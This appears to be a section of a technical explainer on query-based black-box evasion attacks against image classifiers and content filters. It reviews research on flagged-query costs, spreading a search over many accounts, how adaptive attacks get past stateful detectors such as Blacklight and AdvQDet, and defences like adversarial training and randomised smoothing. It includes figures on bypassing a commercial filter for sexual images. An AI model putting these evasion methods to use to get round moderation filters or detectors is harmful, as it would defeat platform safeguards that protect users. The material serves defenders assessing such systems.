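The table treats all queries as equal, but on many services some are riskier than others. A social network that filters sexual images will accept holiday photographs all day. If it blocks an upload, it may also restrict the account. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the model classifies it as bad content, whatever the picture really shows. A harmless picture of a puppy is a flagged query if the filter gets it wrong, and a successful adversarial example is not. They propose measuring an attack by its total cost:

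cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

The base cost is the money, time and bandwidth that any query uses. The penalty is what a flagged query adds to that, such as part of the cost of replacing a banned account.

Under this formula, the attack with fewer queries often has the lower cost, but not always. Suppose each form costs the lender's applicant 1 and each rejection adds 20. The label-only search described earlier took 16 queries, 13 of which were rejected, so its cost is 16 + 13 × 20 = 276. The applicant who saw scores needed three queries, all of which were rejected, so the cost is 3 + 3 × 20 = 63.

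An untargeted score-based attack on a filter also starts from an input that the filter flags, so every query before the first success is flagged. At Square Attack's average of 73 queries on ResNet-50, 72 would be flagged. However, Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that any security-critical system returns scores, and they concentrate on label-only attacks.

They measured these on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, treating the original label of each picture as the one that triggers a flag. The table gives the median number of queries needed to bring the median change down to an ℓ2 distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255:

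| Distance | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

The fair comparison for RayS is HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version, which needed about seven times as many flagged queries. A higher proportion of RayS's queries are flagged, but it makes so few in total that it is still more efficient, however heavily flagged queries are penalized.

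On real platforms, a flagged query can limit an attacker much more than an unflagged one. According to the policies that Debenedetti and colleagues consulted in October 2023, Meta stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, with stronger measures after that. Facebook users could upload 1,000 photographs to one album. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess means five to ten. They estimate that one account could make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones over a few days. Salmani and colleagues point out that if half of the queries in an ordinary label-only attack are flagged and the limit is ten violations, the attacker loses the account after about 20 posts.

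### Avoiding flags, and what it costs

An attacker can redesign the search to cause fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues did this for several attacks and cut the flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3. The price was more unflagged queries, in some cases vastly more. These approximate ImageNet figures follow from the counts above and the ratios they report:

| Attack | Flagged, before and after | Unflagged, before and after |
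|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2) | 953 → 610 | 800 → 1.1 million |
| OPT, fewest flags | 4,975 → 690 | 4,760 → 1.7 million |
| OPT, compromise version | 4,975 → 1,220 | 4,760 → 22,000 |
| RayS, fewest flags | 244 → 103 | 84 → 290 |
| RayS, compromise version | 244 → 138 | 84 → 77 |

For HopSkipJump, the exchange saves about 340 flagged queries but adds 1.1 million others, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than about 3,300 times the base cost. That threshold falls within the range the researchers estimate for social networks, so the exchange may not be worthwhile there. They conclude that ℓ2 attacks of this kind are probably impractical against real services. The changes to RayS are worthwhile almost regardless of the penalty, and its compromise version does better on both flagged and other queries. The compromise version of OPT still causes more flags than the ordinary HopSkipJump.

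These results also show that the theorems are a poor basis for choosing a limit. Debenedetti and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate in their altered OPT attack needs fewer flagged queries than the one in Sign-OPT by a factor of d², where d is the size of the input. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that factor is about 23 billion. In the experiment, the altered OPT attack made 686 flagged queries and ordinary Sign-OPT made 1,528, or 2.2 times as many. The proof describes how upper bounds on flagged queries grow with the size of the input and ignores constant factors, so it doesn't predict the actual counts.

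The researchers also tested both versions of RayS on a commercial filter for sexual images. The filter rated each image from 1 to 5, and they counted ratings of 4 and 5 as flagged. They used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had rated as sexual with high confidence, far more than the three to five images in earlier tests of this kind. To reach a median ℓ∞ change of 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The altered version needed 311 queries, 79 of which were flagged. By these figures, the altered version needed 38 percent more queries, although the paper elsewhere reports an increase of 21 percent.

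The filter was much harder to fool than the laboratory models. The permitted change was four times as large as in the ImageNet tests, and people could see it, though the images kept their sexual content. The researchers think the filter was harder to fool mainly because it accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness steps. A change smaller than one step disappears, so the attacker can't measure distances as finely as in the laboratory. The attack also faced no real penalties in this test, because customers of such a filter are supposed to send it sexual images. The company therefore charged the same for every query and had no reason to block anyone for a high rating.

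Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the effect of penalties by applying Meta's limit of seven violations. The ordinary attack would use up 25 accounts and the altered one 12, assuming the attacker abandons each account at its first one-day restriction. An attacker who waited a day and continued to the tenth violation would need 18 accounts for the ordinary attack or 8 for the altered one.

Attacks designed only to avoid flags can use up more accounts than they save. Salmani and colleagues give an example based on X's limits, in which an attack makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. With ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. The unflagged ones use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit of 2,400 posts. Ten accounts could instead send the million posts in 42 days, but the platform would then have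 six weeks to notice accounts that post 2,400 pictures every day.

Salmani and colleagues therefore adapted label-only attacks to any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries. In their formula, an unflagged query counts as 1 and a flagged one counts as c*, which can be any value from 1 upwards. Ordinary attacks suit a c* of 1, while those of Debenedetti and colleagues suit an infinite c*. Across several image models, the adapted attacks had a lower weighted query total and made smaller changes to the images, with improvements of up to 40 percent in some settings. Salmani and colleagues report an advantage even when c* is infinite.

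Their analysis suggests that heavier penalties bring diminishing returns against an attacker who adapts to them. If the attacker ignores the penalties, the cost of the attack rises roughly in proportion to them. If the attacker adapts, the proven upper limit on the cost of a search along one line grows as c* / log(c* + 1), where c* is the penalty as a multiple of the base cost. A tenfold increase in the penalty, from 100 to 1,000 times the base cost, therefore raises this limit by a factor of about 6.7. At 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the adapted search.

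### Limits on accounts, people and flags

The two attacks on the commercial filter show how much depends on what a provider counts. Suppose a platform with the same filter imposed one of these limits:

| Limit | Ordinary RayS (225 queries, 172 flagged) | Altered RayS (311 queries, 79 flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries a day per account | one account | one account |
| Seven flagged queries per account | 25 accounts | 12 accounts |
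| Seven flagged queries per verified person | 25 identities | 12 identities |
| Seven flagged queries across all linked accounts | stopped after about 9 queries | stopped after about 28 queries |

The last row assumes that flags come at a steady rate and that the platform recognises every account the attacker uses.

A plain limit per account can't stop either attack unless it is below 225 queries, and even then an attacker could divide the search between two accounts. It also restricts honest heavy users more than any other limit does. A company that checks its customers' uploads through a single account may need 1,000 queries a minute. A provider can give such a company a higher limit, but then an attacker who is one of its customers can run the search through the company's website. The provider sees only the company's account, so the company has to limit its own users.

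Counting flagged queries is a more precise test, because a search produces many of them and an ordinary user few. But honest users also get flagged by mistake, in proportion to how much they upload. For another test, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a filter to flag pictures of dogs. It classified about 97 percent of all images correctly, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.7 percent of the pictures without dogs. At that rate, someone who never uploaded a picture of a dog would reach a seventh flag after about 400 pictures. A commercial filter should make fewer mistakes, but a photographer who uploads tens of thousands of pictures would still need violations to expire, or a quick way to appeal.

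Penalties for flags only make sense where flagged content is unwelcome. A lender expects to reject many honest applicants, and a general image labeller has no bad labels at all. A company that sells a filter, like the one in the commercial test, also has customers who send it bad images as part of their business. If a social network buys its filter from a company that also sells access to the public, an attacker could search through the public service without penalty and upload only the finished image to the network, which could then find no violations even if it counted them perfectly.

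Verifying identity makes each new account more expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers can buy Facebook accounts, so replacing a banned one may take little more than money. A platform that requires an identity document forces the attacker to find 12 or 25 people willing to lend theirs, or to steal or forge them. That stops casual attackers, but not someone with a supply of stolen identities, like the man who defrauded California's unemployment office. Honest users give up privacy, and people without suitable documents lose access. The check adds little burden for a lender, which already has to know who its applicants are, but it would change the character of a site where people post anonymously.

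Limits across accounts are the strictest of the four, if the provider can tell which accounts belong together. A shared payment card or device is good evidence. A shared internet address is weaker, because everyone in an office or a student residence may use the same one, and an allowance of seven flags shared by 500 students would block people who had done nothing. A platform can reduce this harm by using a delay or an extra check when the evidence is weak, and suspending accounts only when it is strong. An attacker who uses a different card, device and address for each account gets a fresh allowance with each one.

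## Can the provider recognise the search while it is under way?

An attacker can spread a search over accounts that seem unrelated, but the queries still resemble one another. Each one tests a small change to the same input, so the provider receives hundreds or thousands of near-copies, which ordinary users rarely send. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for this pattern. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet pictures and found that successive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer to each other than two randomly chosen photographs.

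A cluster of similar queries stands out only when each input contains many numbers. Suppose the lender raises an alarm whenever a new form lies within 0.2 of two earlier ones. An applicant who submits (1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) triggers the alarm with the third form. But if a thousand honest applicants are spread evenly over values of a from 0 to 3 and b from 0 to 5, a new form has about eight earlier ones within 0.2, so nearly every new honest applicant triggers it too. Two photographs of different scenes are almost never that close, because thousands of their pixel values would have to nearly match.

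### Fifty nearest neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind. It handles each query in four steps:

1. A small neural network called an encoder turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, reducing a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 256. The researchers trained it on pairs of images, so that an image and a rotated, cropped or brightened copy get similar lists, while two different images get dissimilar ones.
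2. The detector finds the 50 most similar lists among earlier queries from the same account.
3. It averages the 50 distances and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold.
4. The provider bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries, and clears its history.

In symbols, the detector raises an alarm when

(1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖ < τ

where E is the encoder, the sum runs over the 50 nearest stored queries xⱼ, and τ is the threshold. The researchers chose τ so that only 0.1 percent of the training images would cause an alarm if someone submitted them all in random order. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same rate of false alarms, but the gain levels off at about 50. The price is that the detector can't react until an account has 50 stored queries.

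In a test of the detector against targeted, label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while the label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one alarm per 51 queries, which is about as fast as this detector can react. The attacks still succeeded every time because the attacker could continue from a new account after each ban. The detector was meant to increase the number of accounts an attacker needs.

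Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who know about the detector and disguise each query before sending it. Most disguises damaged the search more than they hid it. The best one succeeded 76 percent of the time and set off an average of 97 alarms per success. When the detector compared raw pixels instead of encodings, the same disguise set off only 12, so the encoder was responsible for much of the detection.

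Ninety-seven accounts looked like a lot for an attack to need in 2019, but attacks have become faster since. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran ordinary untargeted attacks against the same detector. Square Attack succeeded on 98 percent of images with an average of 2 accounts, and SurFree, a label-only attack, succeeded on all of them with an average of 3. They took 67 and 146 queries respectively, including about 50 that only tested how the detector treats accounts. A detector that has to wait for 50 queries is of little use against a search that may be over by then.

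### Fingerprints shared by all accounts

Blacklight, the detector Li and colleagues built, reacts sooner and compares queries from every account. Comparing whole images would be too slow, since it took them 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet image with a million others. Blacklight therefore reduces each image to a fingerprint.

Blacklight first rounds every brightness value in a query image, on the scale from 0 to 255, to steps of 50. It then lays the values out in a row and slides a window along it, 20 values wide for CIFAR-10, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. A hash function turns each window into a hash, a random-looking string of fixed length that nobody can feasibly convert back. Identical windows get the same hash, but outsiders can't calculate it because it also depends on a secret value, the salt. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the query's fingerprint. By default,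 it raises an alarm if more than half of the fingerprint matches that of any earlier query.

If an attacker shifts every pixel value by a quarter of a brightness level, about one value in 200 rounds to a different value. Roughly nine windows in ten stay the same, so about 45 of the 50 hashes should still match. Larger changes alter more of the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It recognised every attack, usually within two to six queries. It took longer to recognise Boundary Attack, up to 40 queries on average, because that attack starts from a different picture. For the other attacks, Blacklight caught more than 90 percent of all queries, while the 2019 detector caught fewer than 2 percent. The 2019 detector missed so many because it clears its history after each alarm.

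The share of attack queries that Blacklight catches matters because it refuses those queries but doesn't ban anyone. An attacker who needs 1,000 answers has to send about 10,000 queries if Blacklight refuses 90 percent of them, and 100,000 if it refuses 99 percent. The limit in these tests was 100,000 queries, and no attack succeeded against Blacklight within it, while attackers who kept going against the 2019 detector succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time.

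Similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack in malware detection, because an attacker can pad a program until two files from the same search look quite different. MalProtect, which Rashid and Such proposed in 2023, therefore combines several signs. It outperformed earlier stateful defences.

### What a refusal gives away

Blacklight's designers assumed that an attacker who can't calculate the fingerprints can't tell which queries will match. Feng and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to calculate them, because every refusal or ban reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one. After enough refusals or bans, the attacker knows roughly how much queries must differ to avoid a match and can adjust the search.

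They adapted six known attacks in this way and ran them against four detectors. Besides Blacklight and the 2019 detector, they tested PIHA, which takes fingerprints of an image's general appearance, and IIoT-SDA, which looks for attacks on a malware classifier for industrial devices. The table shows some of the results, from 100 inputs each:

| Detector and task | Attack | Success, ordinary version | Success, adapted version | Mean queries, adapted version |
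|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, ImageNet | NES | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| PIHA, ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 985 |

At least one attack had a success rate of 99 percent or more against each detector on every dataset. The detectors slowed some attacks, and HopSkipJump failed on half of the ImageNet images. But on CIFAR-10, NES needed only about 1,500 queries against Blacklight, compared with 900 against an undefended model. At the usual price of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost of beating a detector at less than $1 to about $18.

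A stricter threshold, which made Blacklight react to less similar queries, didn't stop the adapted attacks. They moved their queries further apart, and all of them still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. The stricter threshold also raised false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 percent on about a million small images. Running Blacklight and PIHA together didn't help much either, since the adapted Square Attack succeeded on 95 percent of images.

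### A limit on what any detector can catch

How far can a provider tighten the threshold before honest users suffer? Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit for detectors that measure the distance between encodings. They assume that the attacker adds a random change δ to an image, with standard deviation β for each of its d input values. The chance α_det that the detector catches the changed image is then at most the chance that δ is shorter than a certain radius R:

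α_det ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R) = γ(d/2, R²/2β²) / Γ(d/2)

R = (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α_fp)

Here M is the average distance between two ordinary inputs, and α_fp is the chance that two ordinary inputs cause a false alarm. K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the encoder stretches distances. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Together they give the probability that a random change of this kind has length at most R.

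The proof has two steps. First, a detector with few false alarms can't use a threshold much larger than the typical distance between ordinary inputs, because it would then match ordinary inputs with each other. Second, the detector misses any change that moves the encoding further than the threshold.

The limit is correct but loose. In an image with many input values, δ is about β√d long, so the limit falls clearly below 1 only when β√d is about R or larger. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, M is about 116. The attacker's test changes would then also have to reach about 0.3 per value, six times the usual perturbation budget of 0.05, before the theorem rules out perfect detection. False-alarm rates that a provider could accept hardly affect the formula, since raising α_fp from 0.1 to 1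 percent increases R by less than 1 percent.

Real detectors fail much earlier. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images, and on ImageNet both had trouble once β exceeded 0.01. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the detectors failed in 2023, and it doesn't rule out that a better encoder could improve detection. A higher β does have a drawback for the attacker, because gradients estimated from larger changes were less accurate and increased the model's loss by less.

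### Three detectors with perfect records

Papers on three newer detectors report that no attack adapted by Feng and colleagues' method succeeded against these detectors. *AdvQDet* (2024) improves the encoder by further training CLIP's image encoder to give similar encodings to all altered versions of an image, including versions designed to fool it. Across five datasets and seven attacks, AdvQDet detected an average of 97 percent of attacks within three queries and 99 percent within five.

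The other two look at how queries follow one another. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), or QPA, links each query to the most similar earlier one to build a graph of how a search developed. A neural network then classifies the graph as an attack or not. GWAD, by Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, measures the change from each query to the next and compares the directions of successive changes. It collects these comparisons over a few hundred queries and passes them to a classifier trained to recognise the typical pattern of each attack.

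In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues, a team led from Birmingham City University, tested all three in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They found that GWAD and QPA were vulnerable even to the ordinary Square Attack when they measured the perturbation budget in ℓ∞. Most earlier tests of these two detectors had used ℓ2.

Square Attack succeeded against GWAD on more than 99 percent of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 0.05, and GWAD detected 0.7 percent of the queries. But most of those images had changed by more than GWAD's designers allowed in their own tests. The result for a budget of 0.01 is fairer, because nearly all the images on which the attack succeeded also met the designers' limit. Its success rate at that budget was 63.8 percent. GWAD had learned the query patterns of certain attacks, and Square Attack didn't produce those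 patterns.

QPA caught 98 percent of Square Attack's queries, but the attack still succeeded on 32.5 percent of images in a single run. Some images need only a few queries, so the 2 percent that got through were enough. The share of queries a detector catches is therefore a poor measure of protection against fast attacks.

AdvQDet was harder to beat. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on only 4.5 percent of images, all of them with the first query, when there was no history to compare it with. Ali and colleagues then designed a new attack and ran it repeatedly on 200 ImageNet images, with at most 700 queries per run. The success rates below are cumulative, so an image that fell in an early run still counts later:

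| Runs so far | Budget in the latest runs (ℓ∞) | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54% | 35% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49% |

The perturbation budget requires only the final image to stay close to the original. It doesn't limit what the attacker sends before that, so it was wrong to assume that all the queries in a search must resemble each other as whole pictures.

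With random cropping, the service crops each query to a random section and enlarges that section to full size before examining it. This made the disguise less effective, raising the share of queries the detector caught over the 22 runs from 53 to 68 percent. It also lowered the attack's final success rate by 26.5 percentage points. But when the researchers gave a single run 5,000 queries and adjusted the attack, its success rate against the combined defence rose from 11 to 17 percent.

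The 75.5 percent figure calls for caution because AdvQDet's designers had tested it only with a budget of 0.05, and the table doesn't separate the effect of a larger budget from that of more attempts. The attack also used the model's scores, and Ali and colleagues left a label-only version for later work. Still, 39 percent at the original budget is far from the perfect record the designers reported.

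### Forgetting, storing and searching

The repeated runs work because detectors periodically clear their records of past queries. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's store about once a day, and QPA also resets every 24 hours. Blacklight's team calculated that an attacker who stops at each alarm and resumes after the next reset would need about three years, and QPA's team calculated 333 days for their system. These estimates assume that the attacker continues one long search. Ali and colleagues instead started a new search each time from a different random starting point, and 15 runs were enough to beat QPA on 87.5 percent of images, which takes about two weeks with daily resets.

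A provider could keep its query history for longer, and storage is not the main obstacle. AdvQDet estimates that 100 queries from each of a million users would take up 95 GB, or about a kilobyte per query. A service with 10 million queries a day would accumulate that much data in ten days. At the price Chen, Carlini and Wagner quoted in 2019, $0.026 per gigabyte per month, storing 95 GB would cost about $2.50 a month, and storing a full year's history of 3.5 terabytes would cost about $90 a month.

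Searching the history is harder. Ten million queries a day is 116 per second, and comparing each with 100 million stored encodings takes nearly 12 billion comparisons per second. Approximate search can greatly reduce that number. Blacklight avoids most of the comparisons by looking up hashes in a table, so the time per query hardly depends on how many earlier queries it has stored.

But attackers can exploit a quick approximation. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* shows that small, well-placed changes can make Blacklight treat two nearly identical images as unrelated, with far less trial and error than Feng and colleagues' attacks needed.

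A longer history also produces more accidental matches. Suppose the provider accepts false alarms on 0.2 percent of honest queries and compares each query with 10 million others. To stay within that rate, unrelated inputs can match in only about 2 of every 10 billion comparisons. Ten times as much history makes this limit ten times stricter, so the provider has to require closer matches and catches fewer attacks.

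### False alarms on ordinary traffic

At 10 million queries a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means 10,000 false alarms. Blacklight's two settings in Feng and colleagues' tests would produce 20,000 and 90,000. Suppose ten attackers send 1,000 queries each on the same day. Even if the detector flags every one of those queries, about half of all alarms would be false at a rate of 0.1 percent, and about two thirds at 0.2 percent.

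These rates were measured on varied pictures, but many customers send pictures that look alike. The tests in the 2026 paper on score patterns mixed 5,000 ordinary images with 2,000 stills from fixed cameras, which share the same background. Blacklight's average false-alarm rate was 31 percent in the CIFAR-10 tests and 42 percent in the ImageNet tests, though the paper defines this rate in two inconsistent ways. Most of the false alarms came from the stills. Different settings removed almost all the false alarms, but Blacklight then caught only 67 percent of the attack queries in the CIFAR-10 tests and 54 percent in the ImageNet tests.

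AdvQDet had a similar problem with road signs. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, Ali and colleagues found that 91 percent of images of one speed-limit sign matched a sign from another class. A stricter threshold of 0.95 lowered this to 32 percent, but the figure for another speed limit was still 73 percent. An encoder trained to ignore small differences represents signs that differ only in a number almost identically.

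The paper with the camera stills proposes a second check to tell such traffic from an attack. When the detector finds a series of at least 15 similar queries, it analyses the model's scores for them. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Scores for camera stills should vary without a trend. The detector raises the alarm based on the result of the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for dependence between successive values.

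With this check, the detector caught an average of 100 percent of attack queries, with false-alarm rates of 0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 6 percent on ImageNet. The stills in that test were in random order, which would hide any real trend, such as a car slowly crossing the picture, but a separate test with successive stills produced no false alarms. Speed is a bigger concern, because the detector needed an average of 45 queries to recognise an attack on ImageNet, while Square Attack needed a median of 11 on an undefended ResNet-50.

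### Keeping what users send

Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that storing queries for longer than necessary puts users' privacy at risk, which is one reason they keep encodings instead of pictures. But an encoding isn't anonymous, because it is meant to preserve what a picture shows. Researchers have rebuilt recognisable faces from the encodings that face-recognition systems use as templates.

Blacklight's hashes reveal less because nobody can turn them back into pixels. But someone who steals both the hashes and the salt could fingerprint a particular photograph and check whether a user had submitted it. Li and colleagues replace the salt at every reset, which limits this risk to photographs submitted since the last reset, as long as the provider also deletes the old salt. Frequent resets therefore improve privacy, but the risk of repeated attacks is a reason to avoid them.

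### After an alarm

Banning the account is the harshest response and the easiest to carry out, but it does the most harm to honest users, such as a customer with a camera feed, and attackers can move to another account. Delaying the ban makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query caused the alarm, but the gain is small. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate that an attacker can learn about 5.6 bits of information about the detector from each account when bans are immediate. If the provider waits until the number of queries reaches the next power of two, the attacker learns at most 4.4 bits but may get up to twice as many queries from each account.

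Refusing only the suspicious query is much milder, since an honest user loses one answer and the provider doesn't have to work out who is behind the accounts. However, a refusal lets the attacker see that the query was flagged, which is the signal Feng and colleagues used. Random answers would hide that signal at first, but Feng and colleagues point out that an honest user who sends the same picture twice might then get a wrong label. That would give the attacker a misclassification of an unaltered image.

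Delaying answers slows some attacks more than others. Suppose the provider holds back each suspicious answer for 30 seconds. An NES search of 11,550 queries, nearly all of them caught, would take four days if the attacker sent them one after another. But an attacker who sends the 50 queries of each step together waits only 231 times, or less than two hours in total. The full delay applies to methods such as Boundary Attack, where each query depends on the last answer.

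When a query resembles an earlier one, AdvQDet returns the label that the model gave to the earlier one, so a search around one image keeps getting the same answer. This also protects against the finished adversarial example, which gets the original image's label if the detector recognises the resemblance. If the service returns exact scores, an attacker could detect this method, because two different images would have identical scores. False matches are a larger problem. A driver-assistance company could submit a picture of an 80 speed-limit sign and receive the stored label for a 30 sign, with no indication that the answer belonged to another picture.

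Human review avoids automatic mistakes but can't cover every alarm. At one minute each, 20,000 alarms a day would take about 42 people working eight hours each. Reviewing accounts instead of queries takes far less work. If 100,000 accounts send 100 queries a day each and false alarms are independent, an account with five or more in a day would turn up only about once every five days across the whole service. In practice false alarms aren't independent, and the customer with the camera would be flagged every day. A reviewer can recognise that customer once and set a different threshold for the account, but only by looking at the pictures, which the provider must have kept.

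## What should an operator put in place, and how should it be tested?

Limits on queries and scores don't change the model. The lender's boundary is 0.447 from the applicant at (1, 1) whether the lender returns exact scores or only labels. Someone with a good copy of the model can find where to cross the boundary on their own computer and submit the right form on the first attempt. An operator has to change the model to leave attackers fewer places to cross.

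### Training on altered inputs

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of mitigation that have held up against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and adds the altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Formally, the developer looks for parameters θ that minimise the average, over all training examples, of

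max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

so the model trains on the worst change within the budget.

For the lender's model, that change is easy to calculate. With a budget of 0.1 in ℓ∞, raising both figures by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. If (1, 1) is an applicant the lender should reject, the logit moves from −1 to −0.7, and the usual training penalty, the logarithmic loss, rises from 0.313 to 0.403. Training against the larger penalty tends to move the boundary further from such applicants. No formula gives the worst change for a neural network, so the developer searches for it with a white-box attack at every training step. With a ten-step search, training takes about eleven times as much computation.

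Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks that includes Square Attack. The leaderboard's best-known test uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. In a copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, apparently from 2024, the top network labels 93.27 percent of unaltered images correctly and 71.07 percent under attack. Its developers added 50 million synthetic images to the training data, a thousand times as many images as in CIFAR-10's training set. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* still ranks this network first in 2026, but it lists only three networks, so the record may be higher.

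On these figures, an attacker who knows the whole model can change the label of about 24 percent of the images the model classifies correctly. That may be enough for a spammer who can choose among a hundred pictures. The network also misclassifies 6.7 percent of ordinary images, compared with 4.5 percent for the much smaller undefended ResNet-18 mentioned earlier. Accuracy fell more on ImageNet, by about 13 percentage points in the tests by Qin and colleagues.

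### A guarantee that doesn't depend on queries

Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to find but does not prove that none exist. Randomised smoothing can provide that proof for some inputs. The operator makes many copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and returns the label that most copies get. The noise added to each input value has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

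Suppose the top label appears with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. The answer then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. This certified radius is zero when the two labels are equally likely, and it grows as the top label becomes more dominant. With two labels, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

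The proof is based on the worst possible model with the same p_A. Moving the input by δ shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. The label loses the most copies when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, and its probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as the move is shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The lender's boundary is flat, which is this worst case. With σ = 0.5, the model rejects 81.4 percent of the noisy copies of (1, 1). Φ⁻¹(0.814) is 0.894, and multiplying it by 0.5 gives a radius of 0.447, which is the true distance from (1, 1) to the boundary.

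The certificate covers every point within the radius, including untested ones, so extra queries cannot find a wrong label there, even if the attacker sees scores, owns a copy of the model or uses a thousand accounts. The certificate also applies to changes made before upload. If an uploaded picture has a radius of 0.75 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original would have received the same label.

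For a neural network, the operator has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. The table shows the largest radius that the operator can claim with 99.9 percent confidence when σ is 0.5 and every copy gets the same label:

| Noisy copies | Lowest plausible p_A | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |

Any of these would exclude the average change of 0.37 that the white-box attack on Inception-v3 needed. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can make an ℓ2 change of up to 19.4 to a 224 × 224 colour image. A radius of 1.60, spread evenly over that image, covers a change of only about one brightness level in 255. Cropping or blurring, which the phishing offenders used, can easily exceed that radius.

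The input-noise defences described earlier use one noisy copy per query, which is why the applicant at (1.4, 1) could resubmit the same form until the lender accepted it. If the lender instead took the majority decision over 1,000 noisy copies, an applicant with a 19 percent chance of acceptance on each copy would practically never be accepted. When the vote is close, the result can still vary between attempts, so a careful operator sends such cases to a person.

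Smoothing multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of copies, and the noise makes the model less accurate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs. A newer version cleans the noisy copies with a pretrained denoising model before passing them to a standard classifier. Formal verification, the third mitigation, analyses the network's calculations directly, without adding noise, but it needs too much computation and supports too few operations to work on many large networks.

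### What is advice and what is law

Vassilev and colleagues recommend three mitigations against evasion, but hiding scores and limiting queries are not among them. Their NIST document is voluntary guidance, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

MITRE ATLAS, which is also voluntary, covers access limits in more detail. These are its most relevant entries, under the names in use since 31 July 2026:

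| Entry | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| M0002, Predictive AI Output Obfuscation | return only what the application needs, and withhold or round scores and rankings |
| M0003, Predictive AI Model Hardening | adversarial training, certified methods, robust designs and defensive distillation |
| M0004, Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | limit each user, key, customer or device, with both short-term limits and longer quotas |
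| M0015, Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection | look for altered inputs and for query patterns typical of a search |
| M0019, Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | verify users' identities and monitor their queries |
| M0024, AI Telemetry Logging | record the model's inputs and outputs |

Operators should cite mitigations by number, because their names change. Prompt Risk DB, a third-party copy of MITRE's catalogue, still lists M0004 as "Restrict Number of AI Model Queries", and MITRE (2026) now updates the catalogue monthly.

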